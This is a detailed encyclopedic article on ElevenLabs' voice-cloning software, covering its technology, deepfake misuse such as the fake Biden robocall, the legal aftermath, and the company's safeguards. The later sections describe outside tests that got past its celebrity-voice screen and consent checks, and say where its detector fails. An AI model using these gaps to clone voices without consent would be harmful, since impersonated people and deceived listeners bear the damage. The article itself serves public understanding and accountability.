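# ElevenLabs: voice cloning, deepfake misuse and the company's safeguards

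## The company, its technology and the first misuse, 2022 to 2023

ElevenLabs, a company headquartered in London, makes software that produces synthetic speech. Its best-known product is text-to-speech (TTS), which turns written text into spoken audio. A customer can have a text read by one of the company's ready-made voices or by a voice clone, a synthetic voice that the software builds from recordings of a particular person to imitate them. Publishers and video makers use the software for narration, and businesses and governments use it to run automated telephone agents. In September 2026 the company reported that it had 800 staff and that its models supported more than 90 languages (ElevenLabs, 2026).

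The software can copy a voice from recordings of the speaker, who does not have to be present, agree or even know. People can therefore use it to restore the voice of someone who has lost the ability to speak, or to make an audio deepfake, which is synthetic speech presented as a real recording of a real person. Audio deepfakes appeared within a week of ElevenLabs' public launch.

### Founding and launch

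Piotr Dąbkowski, a former machine learning engineer at Google, and Mati Staniszewski, a former deployment strategist at the data-analysis company Palantir, founded ElevenLabs in 2022. Both grew up in Poland and reportedly got the idea from watching badly dubbed American films. On Polish television, a single narrator commonly reads every part over the original soundtrack, so all the characters share one flat voice. Software that could reproduce each actor's voice in another language would avoid this. The company's name refers to November 11, Poland's independence day.

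The first investors valued the business at $9 million in 2022, according to ElevenLabs (2026). In January 2023 the founders announced that they had raised $2 million in a round led by the Czech firm Credo Ventures. They opened a public test version on January 23, Gizmodo reported. Anyone could sign up quickly and use it for free. Its VoiceLab feature cloned voices from a clean sample of about a minute.

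### How the software copies a voice

Engineers built each voice in older speech software from many hours of one actor's studio recordings. Researchers have since found ways to spread most of that effort over thousands of speakers, so each new voice takes very little work. Two examples are a design that Jia, Zhang and colleagues at Google described in 2018 and VALL-E, which Microsoft researchers presented in January 2023, the month ElevenLabs launched.

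Engineers first train a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, on a large collection of recorded speech and the matching text. For VALL-E, this was about 60,000 hours of English from some 7,000 speakers. The network predicts the sound of a passage, a program measures how far the prediction is from the real recording, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to reduce the difference. After enough rounds, the network has learned what speakers of a language have in common, such as how spellings map to sounds and where readers pause.

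Two people reading the same sentence sound different, so the network also needs an input that specifies whose voice to produce. In the Google design, a second network, the speaker encoder, supplies this by converting a few seconds of speech into a list of 256 numbers, which can be pictured as the coordinates of a point. The encoder is trained to place clips of the same person close together and clips of different people far apart, whatever the words. As a result, the coordinates reflect features like pitch and timbre, and very little of what the person was saying. Such a list is a kind of voiceprint, a mathematical description of the features that distinguish one person's voice from others.

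In the last step, generation, the user types a new text. The main network uses the text and the speaker's numbers to predict a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. Another network turns the spectrogram into a sound wave. VALL-E instead uses a compression program to reduce audio to a sequence of codes from a fixed set. Its network then predicts one code after another from the text and a three-second sample of the speaker, much as a chatbot predicts the next word, in effect continuing the sample in the same voice.

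Neither design requires the target speaker to appear in the training data, which is why such a short sample is enough. The computation also does not depend on where the sample came from, so a clean clip from an interview works as well as one the speaker recorded for the purpose.

ElevenLabs has published little about its own models, and most of it describes what they do. It has named them, from Eleven v1 to Eleven v4, listed their languages, and said that they interpret the context of a passage and adjust intonation and pacing to fit. In its launch material, the company did not describe the architecture or identify the training recordings, which later became a subject of lawsuits. We can therefore only infer from text-to-speech research that its models rely on some numerical representation of the speaker. The inference is fairly safe, because the well-known methods of cloning a voice from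 a minute of audio all use something similar.

ElevenLabs offers two kinds of voice clone. An Instant Voice Clone is made quickly from a short sample. A Professional Voice Clone is a closer copy, made by training on much more audio. The news site Vice reported that the company was already advertising professional cloning on its website in January 2023 and claimed it could reproduce any accent.

The extra training suggests a technical difference between the two kinds of clone. An instant clone probably gives the existing network a new speaker representation, while a professional clone probably changes the network's weights to suit one person, which takes longer but can capture habits of stress or accent that the representation would miss. A large amount of audio does not by itself mean that the model was retrained. In *I Cloned Myself With AI. She Fooled My Bank and My Family*, a Wall Street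 Journal column, Stern (2023) described uploading about 90 minutes of speech from old videos and having a working clone in under two minutes, which is very little time for retraining.

### The celebrity clips on 4chan

On Sunday, January 29, 2023, six days after the launch, users of the anonymous web forum 4chan posted clips in cloned celebrity voices. Vice, which broke the story, described a voice that sounded like the actor Emma Watson reading from *Mein Kampf* and one that sounded like the commentator Ben Shapiro making racist remarks about the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. In another widely shared clip, an imitation of Joe Biden's voice announced that American troops would go to Ukraine, according to PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes after 'voice cloning' tool used to make celebrities*.

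At first only circumstantial evidence connected the clips with ElevenLabs. One 4chan post that gathered many of them also linked to the test version. AFP's *AI voice tool 'misused' as deepfakes flood web forum* (2023) reported that many posts mentioned the company by name and that some users claimed it had banned them. On the Monday, ElevenLabs largely confirmed the connection by acknowledging "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases", and it soon added that free, anonymous accounts had created the malicious content. It did not identify particular clips, so nobody outside the company can say which of them came from its software.

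In a second incident, attackers posted clips on Twitter in which synthetic copies of voice actors' voices read out the actors' home addresses, and boasted that they had used ElevenLabs. The company replied that its software had made only one other clip, which contained no address. Vice corrected its report to say that the same attackers had used ElevenLabs, but not for the recordings with the addresses. The correction relied on records that only the company could inspect.

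ElevenLabs had first asked its users which safeguards to add, suggesting payment details, full identification, or a manual check of every cloning request. It chose payment, and by February 1, when The Verge updated *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023), it had announced its new measures on Twitter. The company limited cloning to paid plans, while free accounts kept text-to-speech with ready-made voices. It said that it had always been able to trace a clip to the user who generated it, and that it was now tracking and banning accounts that broke its rules. It also promised to release a tool the following week that would let anyone check whether a clip came from ElevenLabs.

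ElevenLabs also suggested having users read a set text aloud, so that the sample would have to come from the person at the keyboard. This would have addressed the problem more directly, but the company did not adopt it in the first round of changes.

### Two bank tests and the limits of a payment record

Later in February a reporter at Vice used an ElevenLabs clone of the reporter's own voice to pass the telephone voice check at Lloyds Bank in Britain. The system accepted the clone after several failed attempts and gave access to the bank account's balance and a list of recent transactions. The reporter had made the clone without giving ElevenLabs any identification or payment details, possibly because the reporter's ElevenLabs account predated the new rules. If so, the paywall did not at first apply to the earliest users, the group that included the 4chan users.

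Stern repeated the experiment in April with the American bank Chase. The bank's automated system accepted the clone as Stern's voice and connected the call to a representative. When a video intern imitated Stern, the system required more verification. The clone was less convincing to Stern's family. Stern's sister thought it sounded just right but noticed that it never paused for breath, and Stern's father became suspicious because the voice sounded like a recording.

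Both reporters cloned their own voices, and neither test involved a theft. Lloyds said that it knew of no case in which a fraudster had used a synthetic voice against its customers and that its voice check was one layer among several. Chase said that callers must supply further information before they can carry out transactions. The tests therefore showed that a clone from a cheap commercial service could pass an automated voice check at two large banks, but not that anyone could empty an account. This is unsurprising, because a voice check compares the caller's voiceprint with a stored one, and a good clone is designed to match the original voice's measurable features closely. Google's 2018 speaker encoder came out of work on speaker verification, the same task the banks' voice checks performed.

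Stern's test also showed that the February measures still let users clone a voice without proving consent. Plans with cloning started at $5 a month, and Stern only had to click a button declaring that she had the "necessary rights or consents" to the audio. Anyone could have done the same with her recordings. Synthesia, a London company whose video avatars she also tested, required the speaker to give consent aloud in the recording. When Stern asked Staniszewski about the risk of misuse, he said that cloning required a paid account, so ElevenLabs could trace any violation to an account holder, ban that person and help the authorities if someone had broken the law.

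That response addresses accountability after misuse. A card number can lead investigators to whoever paid, unless the card is stolen, and the fee and loss of anonymity will deter some people who only want to cause trouble on a forum. ElevenLabs conceded that a paywall "won't always prevent abuse". Payment details identify the customer but don't show whether the speaker consented, so a customer with a valid card in their own name can upload a stranger's voice as easily as their own. Tracing also can't begin until someone finds a clip, recognizes it as fake and suspects ElevenLabs, and by then the people it was meant to deceive may have heard it.

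### The AI Speech Classifier and the TikTok videos

ElevenLabs had promised to release the public tool the following week, but did not do so until June 20, 2023. In April, Staniszewski told Stern it was still a work in progress. The free tool, called the AI Speech Classifier, estimates how likely it is that a clip was made with ElevenLabs. It let outsiders run a check that only the company could run before, though its reliability was later disputed.

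NewsGuard, a company that rates the trustworthiness of news sources, used it that September. *AI Voice Technology Used to Create Conspiracy Videos on TikTok, at Scale* (Palmer, 2023) identified 17 TikTok accounts that had posted about 5,000 videos since June, many of them apparently with AI narration. By September 25 the videos had drawn 336 million views and 14.5 million likes. They spread false or baseless claims, such as that Barack Obama was connected to his personal chef's death, or that a Covid vaccine had left the actor Jamie Foxx paralyzed and blind. Thirteen of the accounts imitated news outlets, television shows or well-known TikTok accounts.

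The evidence against ElevenLabs in particular is limited to one video, about Obama and the chef, whose narrator Palmer tied to the company. NewsGuard recreated the video's introduction with a stock voice listed on ElevenLabs' site as "Natasha – Valley Girl", and the classifier, which ElevenLabs had pointed NewsGuard to, put the probability that the audio came from ElevenLabs at 98%. The two checks support each other. That video had about 50,700 views, roughly 0.015% of the network's total. Other videos may well have used the same software, but Palmer did not show that they did. The 336 million views are for the whole network, whichever tools its operators used.

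The narration also differed from the 4chan clips in using a ready-made voice, so the operators did not need to clone anyone. The same video contained an audibly robotic imitation of Obama, which Palmer did not trace to any product. Restrictions on cloning would not have applied to the narration, which let the operators produce news-style videos quickly and cheaply. TikTok removed three accounts and one video for breaking its rules on impersonation and manipulated media, and stopped its algorithm from promoting four others.

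### Growth since 2023

ElevenLabs expanded from narration into dubbing in October 2023, conversational voice agents in November 2024, and music generation in August 2025. In February 2025 it released Scribe, a transcription model. The company claimed an industry-leading word error rate (the share of words a system gets wrong) for Scribe, citing its own benchmarks and tests by the independent firm Artificial Analysis.

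Investors' valuation of ElevenLabs rose about 220-fold between June 2023 and September 2026. Confino (2024), in *Another AI unicorn?*, got the January 2024 figure from a person familiar with the deal. Reuters' *ElevenLabs secures $11 billion valuation in latest funding round* (2026) gives the figures for January 2025 and February 2026, and the September 2026 figure comes from ElevenLabs.

| Date | Valuation | Amount | Lead investors |
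|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | about $100 million | $19 million | Andreessen Horowitz, Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross |
| January 2024 | $1.1 billion | $80 million | Andreessen Horowitz |
| January 2025 | $3.3 billion | $180 million | Andreessen Horowitz, ICONIQ Growth |
| February 2026 | $11 billion | $500 million | Sequoia Capital |
| September 2026 | $22 billion | $300 million (sale of staff shares) | Wellington, T. Rowe Price |

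By November 2026, the company's annual recurring revenue (its current subscription and contract income projected over a year) had reached $700 million, according to a Bloomberg report based on one unnamed person and cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *ElevenLabs is in early talks to raise at a $33B valuation*. ElevenLabs had reported $600 million in September. Large organizations accounted for 55% of revenue by then, up from 40% a year earlier.

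## The fake Biden call of January 2024 and its consequences

On the evening of Sunday, January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of New Hampshire voters got a phone call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice. The voice complained that Republicans were pushing Democrats and independents to take part in the primary ("What a bunch of malarkey") and told listeners to save their vote for November. But anyone who voted in the primary could still vote in November's general election.

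Biden's name was not on the ballot because the national party had given the first primary to South Carolina, so supporters were running a write-in campaign (Swenson and Weissert, 2024, *‘What a bunch of malarkey’*). The caller ID showed the cellphone number of Kathleen Sullivan, a former state party chair and the treasurer of a committee behind the write-in campaign. Sullivan told Sherman (2024, *Fake Joe Biden robocall in New Hampshire tells Democrats not to vote*) that about a dozen unfamiliar numbers had called her that day. She complained to the state attorney general the next morning.

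Gail Huntley, a 73-year-old Democrat who planned to write in Biden's name, told Swenson and Weissert that she instantly recognized his voice. At first she assumed that someone had taken his words out of context. She soon decided that the call was a scam, but only because the message made no sense. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, judged the recording a relatively low-quality fake. Phone lines carry only a narrow band of sound, which probably helped hide the fake's flaws.

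### How Kramer and Carpenter made the call

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, reconstructed the operation from emails, texts and subpoenaed company records. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), the political consultant Steve Kramer wrote the script and included "malarkey" because it was Biden's catchphrase. He emailed the script to an acquaintance at 8:57 on the Saturday morning and had two finished versions of the audio by 10:13. Kramer's father paid the acquaintance $150.

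The acquaintance was Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans street magician, who came forward a month later in NBC News' *A magician says a Democratic operative paid him* (2024). Carpenter said he used ElevenLabs and that the job took less than 20 minutes and cost him $1. He also said he had assumed the campaigns had authorized Kramer's voice projects, which included two earlier imitations of Senator Lindsey Graham, apparently for automated polls.

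Kramer hired a telemarketing firm, Voice Broadcasting, to send the message. He supplied a list of likely Democratic primary voters and told the firm to play the recording to both people and answering machines. He chose Sullivan's number from campaign finance filings because he thought people in New Hampshire were more likely to answer a local call. With his permission, the firm added a closing sentence in a different voice that told listeners to ring Sullivan's number if they wanted no more calls. The calls passed through equipment belonging to a sister company, Life Corp, and some entered the telephone network through the carrier Lingo Telecom.

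Voice Broadcasting had placed 9,581 calls by 7:12 p.m., according to the FCC. Early official estimates had ranged from 5,000 to 25,000 recipients. The FCC's figure is better because it comes from the companies' records, but it includes calls that presumably reached nobody.

Kramer admitted his role on February 26, three days after Carpenter's account appeared, and Fortune (2024) reported his explanation that he had meant the call as a warning about AI. His behavior before he admitted it fits that explanation poorly. The morning after the calls, he texted Carpenter a link to a news story with the message "Shhhhhhh". Carpenter also said that Kramer had told him the call could not be traced and had asked him to delete their emails. Kramer had also recently worked for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden in the primary. Phillips's campaign denied knowing about the call, Kramer backed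 the denial, and NBC News found no evidence that the campaign had directed it.

### Tracing the audio to ElevenLabs

For the first few days nobody knew who had made the recording or what software they had used. On January 25 Pindrop, a company that sells voice-fraud detection, published its founder's analysis, *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall* (Balasubramaniyan, 2024). According to the analysis, Pindrop's software removed silence and noise from a 39-second clip, reduced the audio to telephone quality, cut it into 155 segments of 250 milliseconds each and scored every segment from 0 (synthetic) to 1 (authentic). After the first two seconds the score stayed below 0.3, Pindrop's threshold for live speech.

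To identify the product, the software computed what Pindrop calls a fakeprint, a list of numbers that captures traces of the synthesis method, much as a voiceprint captures features of the speaker. Pindrop compared the call's fakeprint with those of 122 TTS systems and reported a 99% likelihood that the audio came from "ElevenLabs or a TTS system using similar components". Pindrop then ran the clip through ElevenLabs' AI Speech Classifier, which gave an 84% probability that the audio was made with ElevenLabs.

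The 99% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The wording could also describe a rival product built from similar parts, and the comparison could only match the call to systems that Pindrop already had on file. Balasubramaniyan also gave no error rate, so outsiders can't tell how often the software gives an equally high score to the wrong product. The 155 segments all come from one recording and share any distortions in it, so they aren't separate tests.

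The 84% score depended on which copy of the call went into the classifier. In *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs … to ban account*, a Bloomberg report, Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024) got 2% with a recording from the attorney general's office and 84% with the version that Pindrop had cleaned. Tuquero (2024), in *AI-generated audio deepfakes are increasing*, repeated the test in March with the attorney general's copy and also got 2%, which the tool labeled "very unlikely". A moderator on ElevenLabs' public support channel said that the classifier could recognize the company's audio only in the raw file. A voter or reporter with only a recording of the phone call would therefore have got the wrong answer from the tool.

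Murphy and colleagues also quoted Siwei Lyu, a deepfake researcher at the University at Buffalo, who concluded that the call was probably made with ElevenLabs. But Lyu had run the call through the same classifier, so his conclusion adds little to Pindrop's result. NBC News did its own analysis and also identified ElevenLabs.

Stronger evidence came from people with direct knowledge. An unnamed person told Murphy and colleagues that ElevenLabs had learned of Pindrop's findings, traced the audio to its creator and suspended the account. ElevenLabs declined to comment on specific incidents at the time, but Tolan, de Puy Kamp and Lah later reported in *How a magician who has never voted found himself at the center* that the company had said it deactivated the account. Carpenter showed NBC News a notice that ElevenLabs had closed his account for "unusual activity", along with what he said was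 the original file, which was longer and clearer than the circulated recording. He also demonstrated his method on a reporter's voice.

Each of these has a weakness. The source was anonymous, the notice did not mention Biden, and Carpenter had an interest in the story. But they are consistent with each other and with Pindrop's result, and there is no serious reason to doubt that the audio came from ElevenLabs. The FCC's order adds no independent proof, because it cites Pindrop and NBC News on this point.

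If the unnamed source was right, ElevenLabs could trace a clip to a customer, as it had promised in 2023. But it did so only after an outside firm had pointed to its software, and the suspension came about three days after the primary. Farid told Tolan and colleagues, "By the time we sort it all out, the election is over". The paywall was no obstacle, since the cheapest paid plan cost $1 a month.

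At the time, ElevenLabs allowed clones of politicians if listeners could clearly tell they were hearing parody. Mati Staniszewski, the company's chief executive, said five of its 40 staff worked on content moderation. Balasubramaniyan urged toolmakers to check that consent to a clone comes from the person whose voice is being cloned. ElevenLabs' later measures included No-Go Voices, a screen meant to block clones of politicians and other high-risk people.

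### Fines, a trial and a lawsuit

On February 8, 2024, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices, including cloned ones, count as artificial under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". A robocaller may still use such a voice if the person called has agreed beforehand or an exemption applies, according to an FCC statement carried by Telecompetitor. The ruling did not require consent from the person whose voice was cloned.

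The FCC fined Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids callers to display false caller information with intent to defraud or cause harm. A violation does not depend on what the caller says. Kramer's offense was the use of Sullivan's number, and the FCC treated the cloned voice as evidence that he intended to deceive. As the law firm blog Inside Global Tech (2024) pointed out, the agency accused neither Kramer nor Lingo of breaking the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, although news reports often present its ruling on that act as its answer to Kramer.

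The FCC fined Kramer $6 million. It checked a sample of 3,000 calls, set a base penalty of $1,000 for each, and doubled the total because he had acted deliberately and caused substantial harm. The act requires only intent, so the FCC did not have to show that the message had kept anyone from voting. Kramer confirmed receiving the proposed fine in May 2024 but never contested it, and the commissioners imposed it in full that September, with one dissent.

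The order gave Kramer 30 days to pay, but it is unclear whether he has. The FCC cannot seize the money itself, but it may refer an unpaid fine to the Justice Department, which then has to sue. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld this system in a case about fines on AT&T and Verizon, and KSTE's *SCOTUS Sides With FCC Over Carrier Fines* (2026) reported that a right to a jury trial arises only if the Justice Department goes to court. A suit to collect from Kramer could therefore put the facts before a jury a second time.

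The FCC alleged that Lingo had broken the rules for authenticating caller ID, under which carriers attach a digital signature to a call to indicate how far they can vouch for the number it displays. The agency proposed a $2 million penalty and settled in August 2024 for $1 million. Lingo also agreed to follow the authentication rules strictly and to check more thoroughly who its customers are and which companies pass calls to it.

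New Hampshire separately charged Kramer with more than two dozen counts of felony voter suppression and misdemeanor impersonation of a candidate (Ramer and Swenson, 2024). At the trial in June 2025, his lawyers argued that the primary had been a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it, and the jury acquitted him. The verdict does not contradict the FCC's order, because the two cases involved different laws. The jury had to decide whether the state had proved violations of its election laws beyond a reasonable doubt, whereas the FCC applied a federal caller ID law, and Kramer offered no defense to the FCC.

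The League of Women Voters, a nonpartisan voting-rights group, also filed a federal civil suit against Kramer and the companies that transmitted the calls. In a declaration for the suit, Sullivan described leaving a restaurant to deal with the callers and spending the whole next day correcting the false message. Carpenter's declaration in the same suit is the source for Kramer's remark that nobody could trace the call.

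None of these proceedings imposed a duty on ElevenLabs, because the laws involved apply to people who place calls, carriers that transmit them and people who deceive voters. The FCC's order named the company's software but required nothing of the company, and neither the state nor the League made it a defendant. Somewhat oddly, Lingo must now find out more about its customers, while ElevenLabs, whose software produced the voice, was left with no legal obligation to ask whose voice a customer was copying.

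### The Munich accord and Operation Undercut

On February 16, 2024, less than four weeks after the call, ElevenLabs and 19 other technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, signed a voluntary accord on AI and elections at the Munich Security Conference. They agreed to work on technology that reduces the risk of deceptive AI election content, assess their models for such risks, try to detect and respond to such content, and be open with the public about their policies.

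The accord covered the 2024 elections and was not binding. It had no penalties, outside auditor or measurable targets, and each commitment applied only where it was relevant to a company's services. It did not require signatories to ban clones of candidates or verify a speaker's consent. It had some value because it gave critics a public text to hold the companies to, but ElevenLabs could have complied with it while changing very little.

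In November 2024 the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future reported that an influence campaign called Operation Undercut had used ElevenLabs audio. It attributed the campaign to the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm under American sanctions. The operators posted videos styled as news reports, many of which aimed to weaken Western support for Ukraine, for instance by portraying Western weapons as useless. The synthetic voices spoke several European languages fluently and without a foreign accent, whereas some of the human narrators had a Russian accent.

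Recorded Future identified the software by submitting clips to ElevenLabs' classifier, which reported a match. The classifier had failed on the phone recording, but it was better suited to these clips because a narrator's voice in an online video is much less degraded than a voice on a phone line. Still, the attribution relies heavily on ElevenLabs' own detector, and nobody who worked on the videos has confirmed it the way Carpenter did for the Biden call.

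Cheap, fluent narration saved the Russian operators the cost of voice actors, but their campaign found hardly any real audience, and Recorded Future judged its effect on public opinion to be minimal. In that respect it was much less successful than the TikTok network that NewsGuard had described a year earlier. Kramer did not need to attract an audience, because he bought a list of phone numbers and had the message delivered to them.

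### Clones that the speaker authorized

Politicians have also used ElevenLabs to clone their own voices. In October 2023 Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, revealed that the city was sending residents recorded calls in which he appeared to speak languages he does not know, including Mandarin and Yiddish. In December 2023 the party of Imran Khan, the jailed former prime minister of Pakistan, played a four-minute speech in Khan's cloned voice at an online rally. The party put the speech together from notes Khan had passed to his lawyers. Jennifer Wexton, a Virginia congresswoman who had lost most of her ability to speak to a neurological disease, addressed the House of Representatives in July 2024 with a clone built from recordings of her earlier speeches. ElevenLabs also runs a voice-restoration program for people in similar situations.

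Unlike in the Biden call, the people whose voices were cloned in all three cases had consented, but listeners could still be misled. Adams said people had stopped him in the street to tell him they hadn't known he spoke Mandarin, and he presented this as a sign that the calls were working. Critics such as Albert Fox Cahn, who ran a New York privacy group, considered it unethical for a mayor to make deepfakes of himself at public expense. The information in the calls was accurate, but some listeners wrongly concluded that Adams spoke Mandarin, and a politician may gain votes by seeming to speak a community's language.

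The public already accepts that politicians read out speeches written by others and speak through interpreters abroad, but audiences know about speechwriters and can hear that an interpreter is someone else. The New Yorkers who praised the mayor's Mandarin evidently did not know about the software, and a sentence at the start of each call could easily have told them. Khan's party labeled its audio as an AI voice based on his notes, although listeners still could not tell which phrases were Khan's and which came from the party. Wexton's case is the least problematic, since her audience knew why she was using the software and the words were hers.

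The FCC is now considering a request from the Club for Growth, a conservative group, to let political callers use artificial or prerecorded voices in calls to cellphones without the recipient's consent. The group argues that this would help campaigns reach voters in more languages, much as Adams did, according to Swenson's *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, replied that campaigns would use the technology to deceive voters, and that the waiver could weaken a major deterrent even though some laws against deception and voter intimidation would still apply. The request was still pending on October 20, 2026, two weeks before the midterm elections, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026).

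## Safeguards and outside tests, 2024 to 2026

Paul Carpenter used ElevenLabs to clone Joe Biden's voice in January 2024, and no check at the company stopped him. ElevenLabs now has several checks. They overlap, so a user who gets past one still faces others, according to the company's *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026).

### From upload to ban

The first check on a new clone is No-Go Voices. When a customer uploads a sample, the software compares it with the voices of public officials, candidates, celebrities and other well-known people, and is supposed to refuse a match. ElevenLabs has not explained how the comparison works, but it presumably relies on voiceprints, as the banks' telephone checks did. The software can recognize only people on the company's list. ElevenLabs put the number of people on it in the hundreds in *An update on our preparation for elections* (2024).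 The company says it expands the list in response to news, user reports and new election cycles.

Some customers must then take a Voice CAPTCHA. The user reads a newly generated text into a microphone, and the software compares this recording with the uploaded sample. If the voices differ, the user is probably trying to clone someone else. Unlike No-Go Voices, this check can protect people whom nobody at ElevenLabs has heard of.

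After a customer creates a clone, ElevenLabs moderates how they use it. Automated systems check for hate speech, fraud, child sexual abuse material and other banned content, and can block some of it before the software produces any audio. Other systems sort finished audio for human reviewers. By autumn 2024 ElevenLabs also had a classifier for political content. But a script in which a caller poses as someone's daughter and asks for money after an accident may contain nothing that a real daughter wouldn't say, so the text alone gives a filter little evidence of fraud.

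If ElevenLabs traces a harmful clip to an account, it may remove the voice, put the customer on probation, ban them or report them to the authorities. Its stated policy on bans seems to have softened. ElevenLabs wrote on a 2025 version of its safety page that it permanently bans users who violate its policies. The current version, *Safety*, mentions bans for "persistent or serious violators". The new wording may only be a more accurate description of what its staff did all along.

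### Which clones require a Voice CAPTCHA

In its 2026 election post, ElevenLabs describes Voice CAPTCHA without specifying which kind of clone it applies to, but the rest of its documentation links the check to Professional Voice Clones. The current safety page mentions "technological verification" only for access to professional cloning, and the developer instructions, *Verify PVC verification captcha*, cover only professional clones.

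According to ElevenLabs' *Instant Voice Cloning*, a customer makes an Instant Voice Clone by uploading or recording audio, naming the voice, confirming that they have "the right and consent" to clone it, and clicking to save. Joanna Stern accepted much the same declaration in April 2023. The one exception, according to ElevenLabs' developer page *Create IVC voice*, is that if the sample matches a "protected voice" in the company's library of shared voices, the user must pass verification before using the clone. No-Go Voices therefore covers celebrities and this extra check covers some people in the library, but most private people are protected only by the customer's statement that they have consent.

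ElevenLabs recommends one to two minutes of audio for an instant clone and accepts as little as ten seconds. A professional clone takes 30 minutes to three hours of good audio, plus several hours of fine-tuning, which confirms that the company retrains a model for each clone. A stranger can find a minute of most people's speech online far more easily than half an hour, so the strictest check applies to the product that is less convenient for impersonating a private person.

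ElevenLabs says it wants to obstruct bad actors while keeping the product "seamless" for everyone else. A live reading takes honest customers some time, and it would shut out people who have lost their voices, such as Jennifer Wexton. That is a good reason to make exceptions, but not to exempt every instant clone. Support staff already look into failed verifications, according to ElevenLabs' *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice*, and could presumably handle such cases too.

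### The test with politicians' voices

The best outside evidence on No-Go Voices comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024). The group, which campaigns against online disinformation, ran its test in May 2024, shortly before the European Parliament elections. Researchers picked the six publicly available cloning tools with the most web traffic and prepared a voice sample of about two minutes for each of eight politicians. They tried to generate five false statements in each voice, including a warning not to vote because of bomb threats at polling stations and an admission of misusing campaign funds.

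The test consisted of 40 attempts per tool, 240 in all. The researchers recorded a safety failure when at least two of them agreed that a clip could mislead people.

| Tool | Convincing clips | Blocked | Unconvincing clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | 14 | 25 | 1 |
| Veed | 27 | 0 | 13 |
| Descript | 34 | 0 | 6 |
| Invideo AI | 38 | 0 | 2 |
| PlayHT | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Speechify | 40 | 0 | 0 |
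| Total | 193 (80%) | 25 (10%) | 22 (9%) |

ElevenLabs did much better than the others, with a failure rate of 35%, and was the only one to block any recordings in the study. It refused to clone the voices of Biden, Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer. It did not block clones of Emmanuel Macron, Ursula von der Leyen or Thierry Breton, then a European commissioner.

The 35% is an average of two opposite results. ElevenLabs blocked all 25 attempts involving the five American and British politicians. It blocked none of the 15 involving the three politicians from the European Union, and 14 of those clips were convincing. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on which politicians the researchers chose. If they had tested only the EU politicians, ElevenLabs would have failed 93% of the time, about as often as its competitors.

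ElevenLabs' rules already banned false claims that could discourage voting, but once the voice had got past No-Go Voices, no moderation filter stopped the bomb-threat statement or any other statement in those 15 clips.

Veed, Descript and Invideo AI required a recording of a set statement before cloning a voice. The researchers got past this requirement and obtained convincing clips in most attempts, although Veed's were often poor. The group favors binding regulation, and its own staff judged which clips were convincing. Independent listeners might have counted somewhat more or fewer convincing clips, but the number of blocked attempts would be the same.

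That autumn, before the American election in November, ElevenLabs reported that it had continuously expanded No-Go Voices. It did not name the people it had added, so it is unclear from the announcement whether the list now includes Macron. The company also announced bans on political campaigning and on mimicking candidates or elected officials. The policy in force in April 2024 had banned impersonating candidates only "for non-satirical purposes" and had allowed political advertising with the company's written approval. The autumn announcement mentioned neither exception.

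### The test with an employee's voice

Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, examined six cloning services in March 2025, and its results for ElevenLabs were much worse. The testers used existing audio of an employee, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only required users to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the legal right to clone the voice. Consumer Reports concluded in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* that these four had failed to take basic steps against unauthorized cloning.

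The other two companies asked more of users. Descript required them to record a consent statement, and Resemble AI required live audio for a customer's first clone. The testers got past both checks, though the Resemble AI imitation was not compelling. Even a flawed check can evidently make a fake worse or harder to produce.

ElevenLabs was the best of six products in one test and in the weaker group in the other, mainly because the tests had different targets. An ordinary employee is not on a list of politicians and celebrities, and an instant clone does not normally trigger a Voice CAPTCHA. The employee test used only one voice, so it can't establish a failure rate, but it can show whether a product requires proof of consent.

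ElevenLabs replied that its protections included customer screening, No-Go Voices, Voice CAPTCHA and signed metadata, according to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*. All of these exist, but none required the testers to prove the employee's consent.

Consumer Reports asked companies to add a technical way to confirm the speaker's consent, but ElevenLabs' current guide to instant cloning still lists only the declaration. Consumer Reports also argued that products with minimal safeguards may violate existing consumer protection law, and it later delivered a petition with more than 75,000 signatures to the Federal Trade Commission (Consumer Reports, *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down*). In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026) filed a complaint with federal and state regulators about Speechify's safeguards.

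Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) had written to Mati Staniszewski that April about voice clones and scams. The letter pointed out that ElevenLabs advertised "hundreds of high quality flirty AI voices", which romance scammers might find useful. These voices are ready-made, so preventing this kind of fraud depends on moderation and on what ElevenLabs knows about its customers.

### Two ways to recognize ElevenLabs audio

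ElevenLabs offers the public two detection tools. The AI Speech Classifier looks for characteristics that the company's models tend to leave in the sound. The Audio Detector, introduced in June 2026, looks for SynthID, a Google DeepMind watermark that the software adds while generating the audio.

When ElevenLabs launched the classifier, it said the tool was more than 99% accurate on unmodified audio and more than 90% accurate on audio that had gone through a codec (a compression program) or had added reverberation. It warned that further processing would lower the figure. The company now reports 99% precision (the share of flagged clips that came from ElevenLabs) and 80% recall (the share of ElevenLabs clips that the tool flags), for unmodified files only. At those rates, the classifier would flag about 800 of 1,000 unmodified ElevenLabs clips, along with about eight clips from other sources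 if the mix resembled the one in the company's test. If ElevenLabs clips were rarer among the files people upload than in the test, false matches would make up a larger share of the flagged clips.

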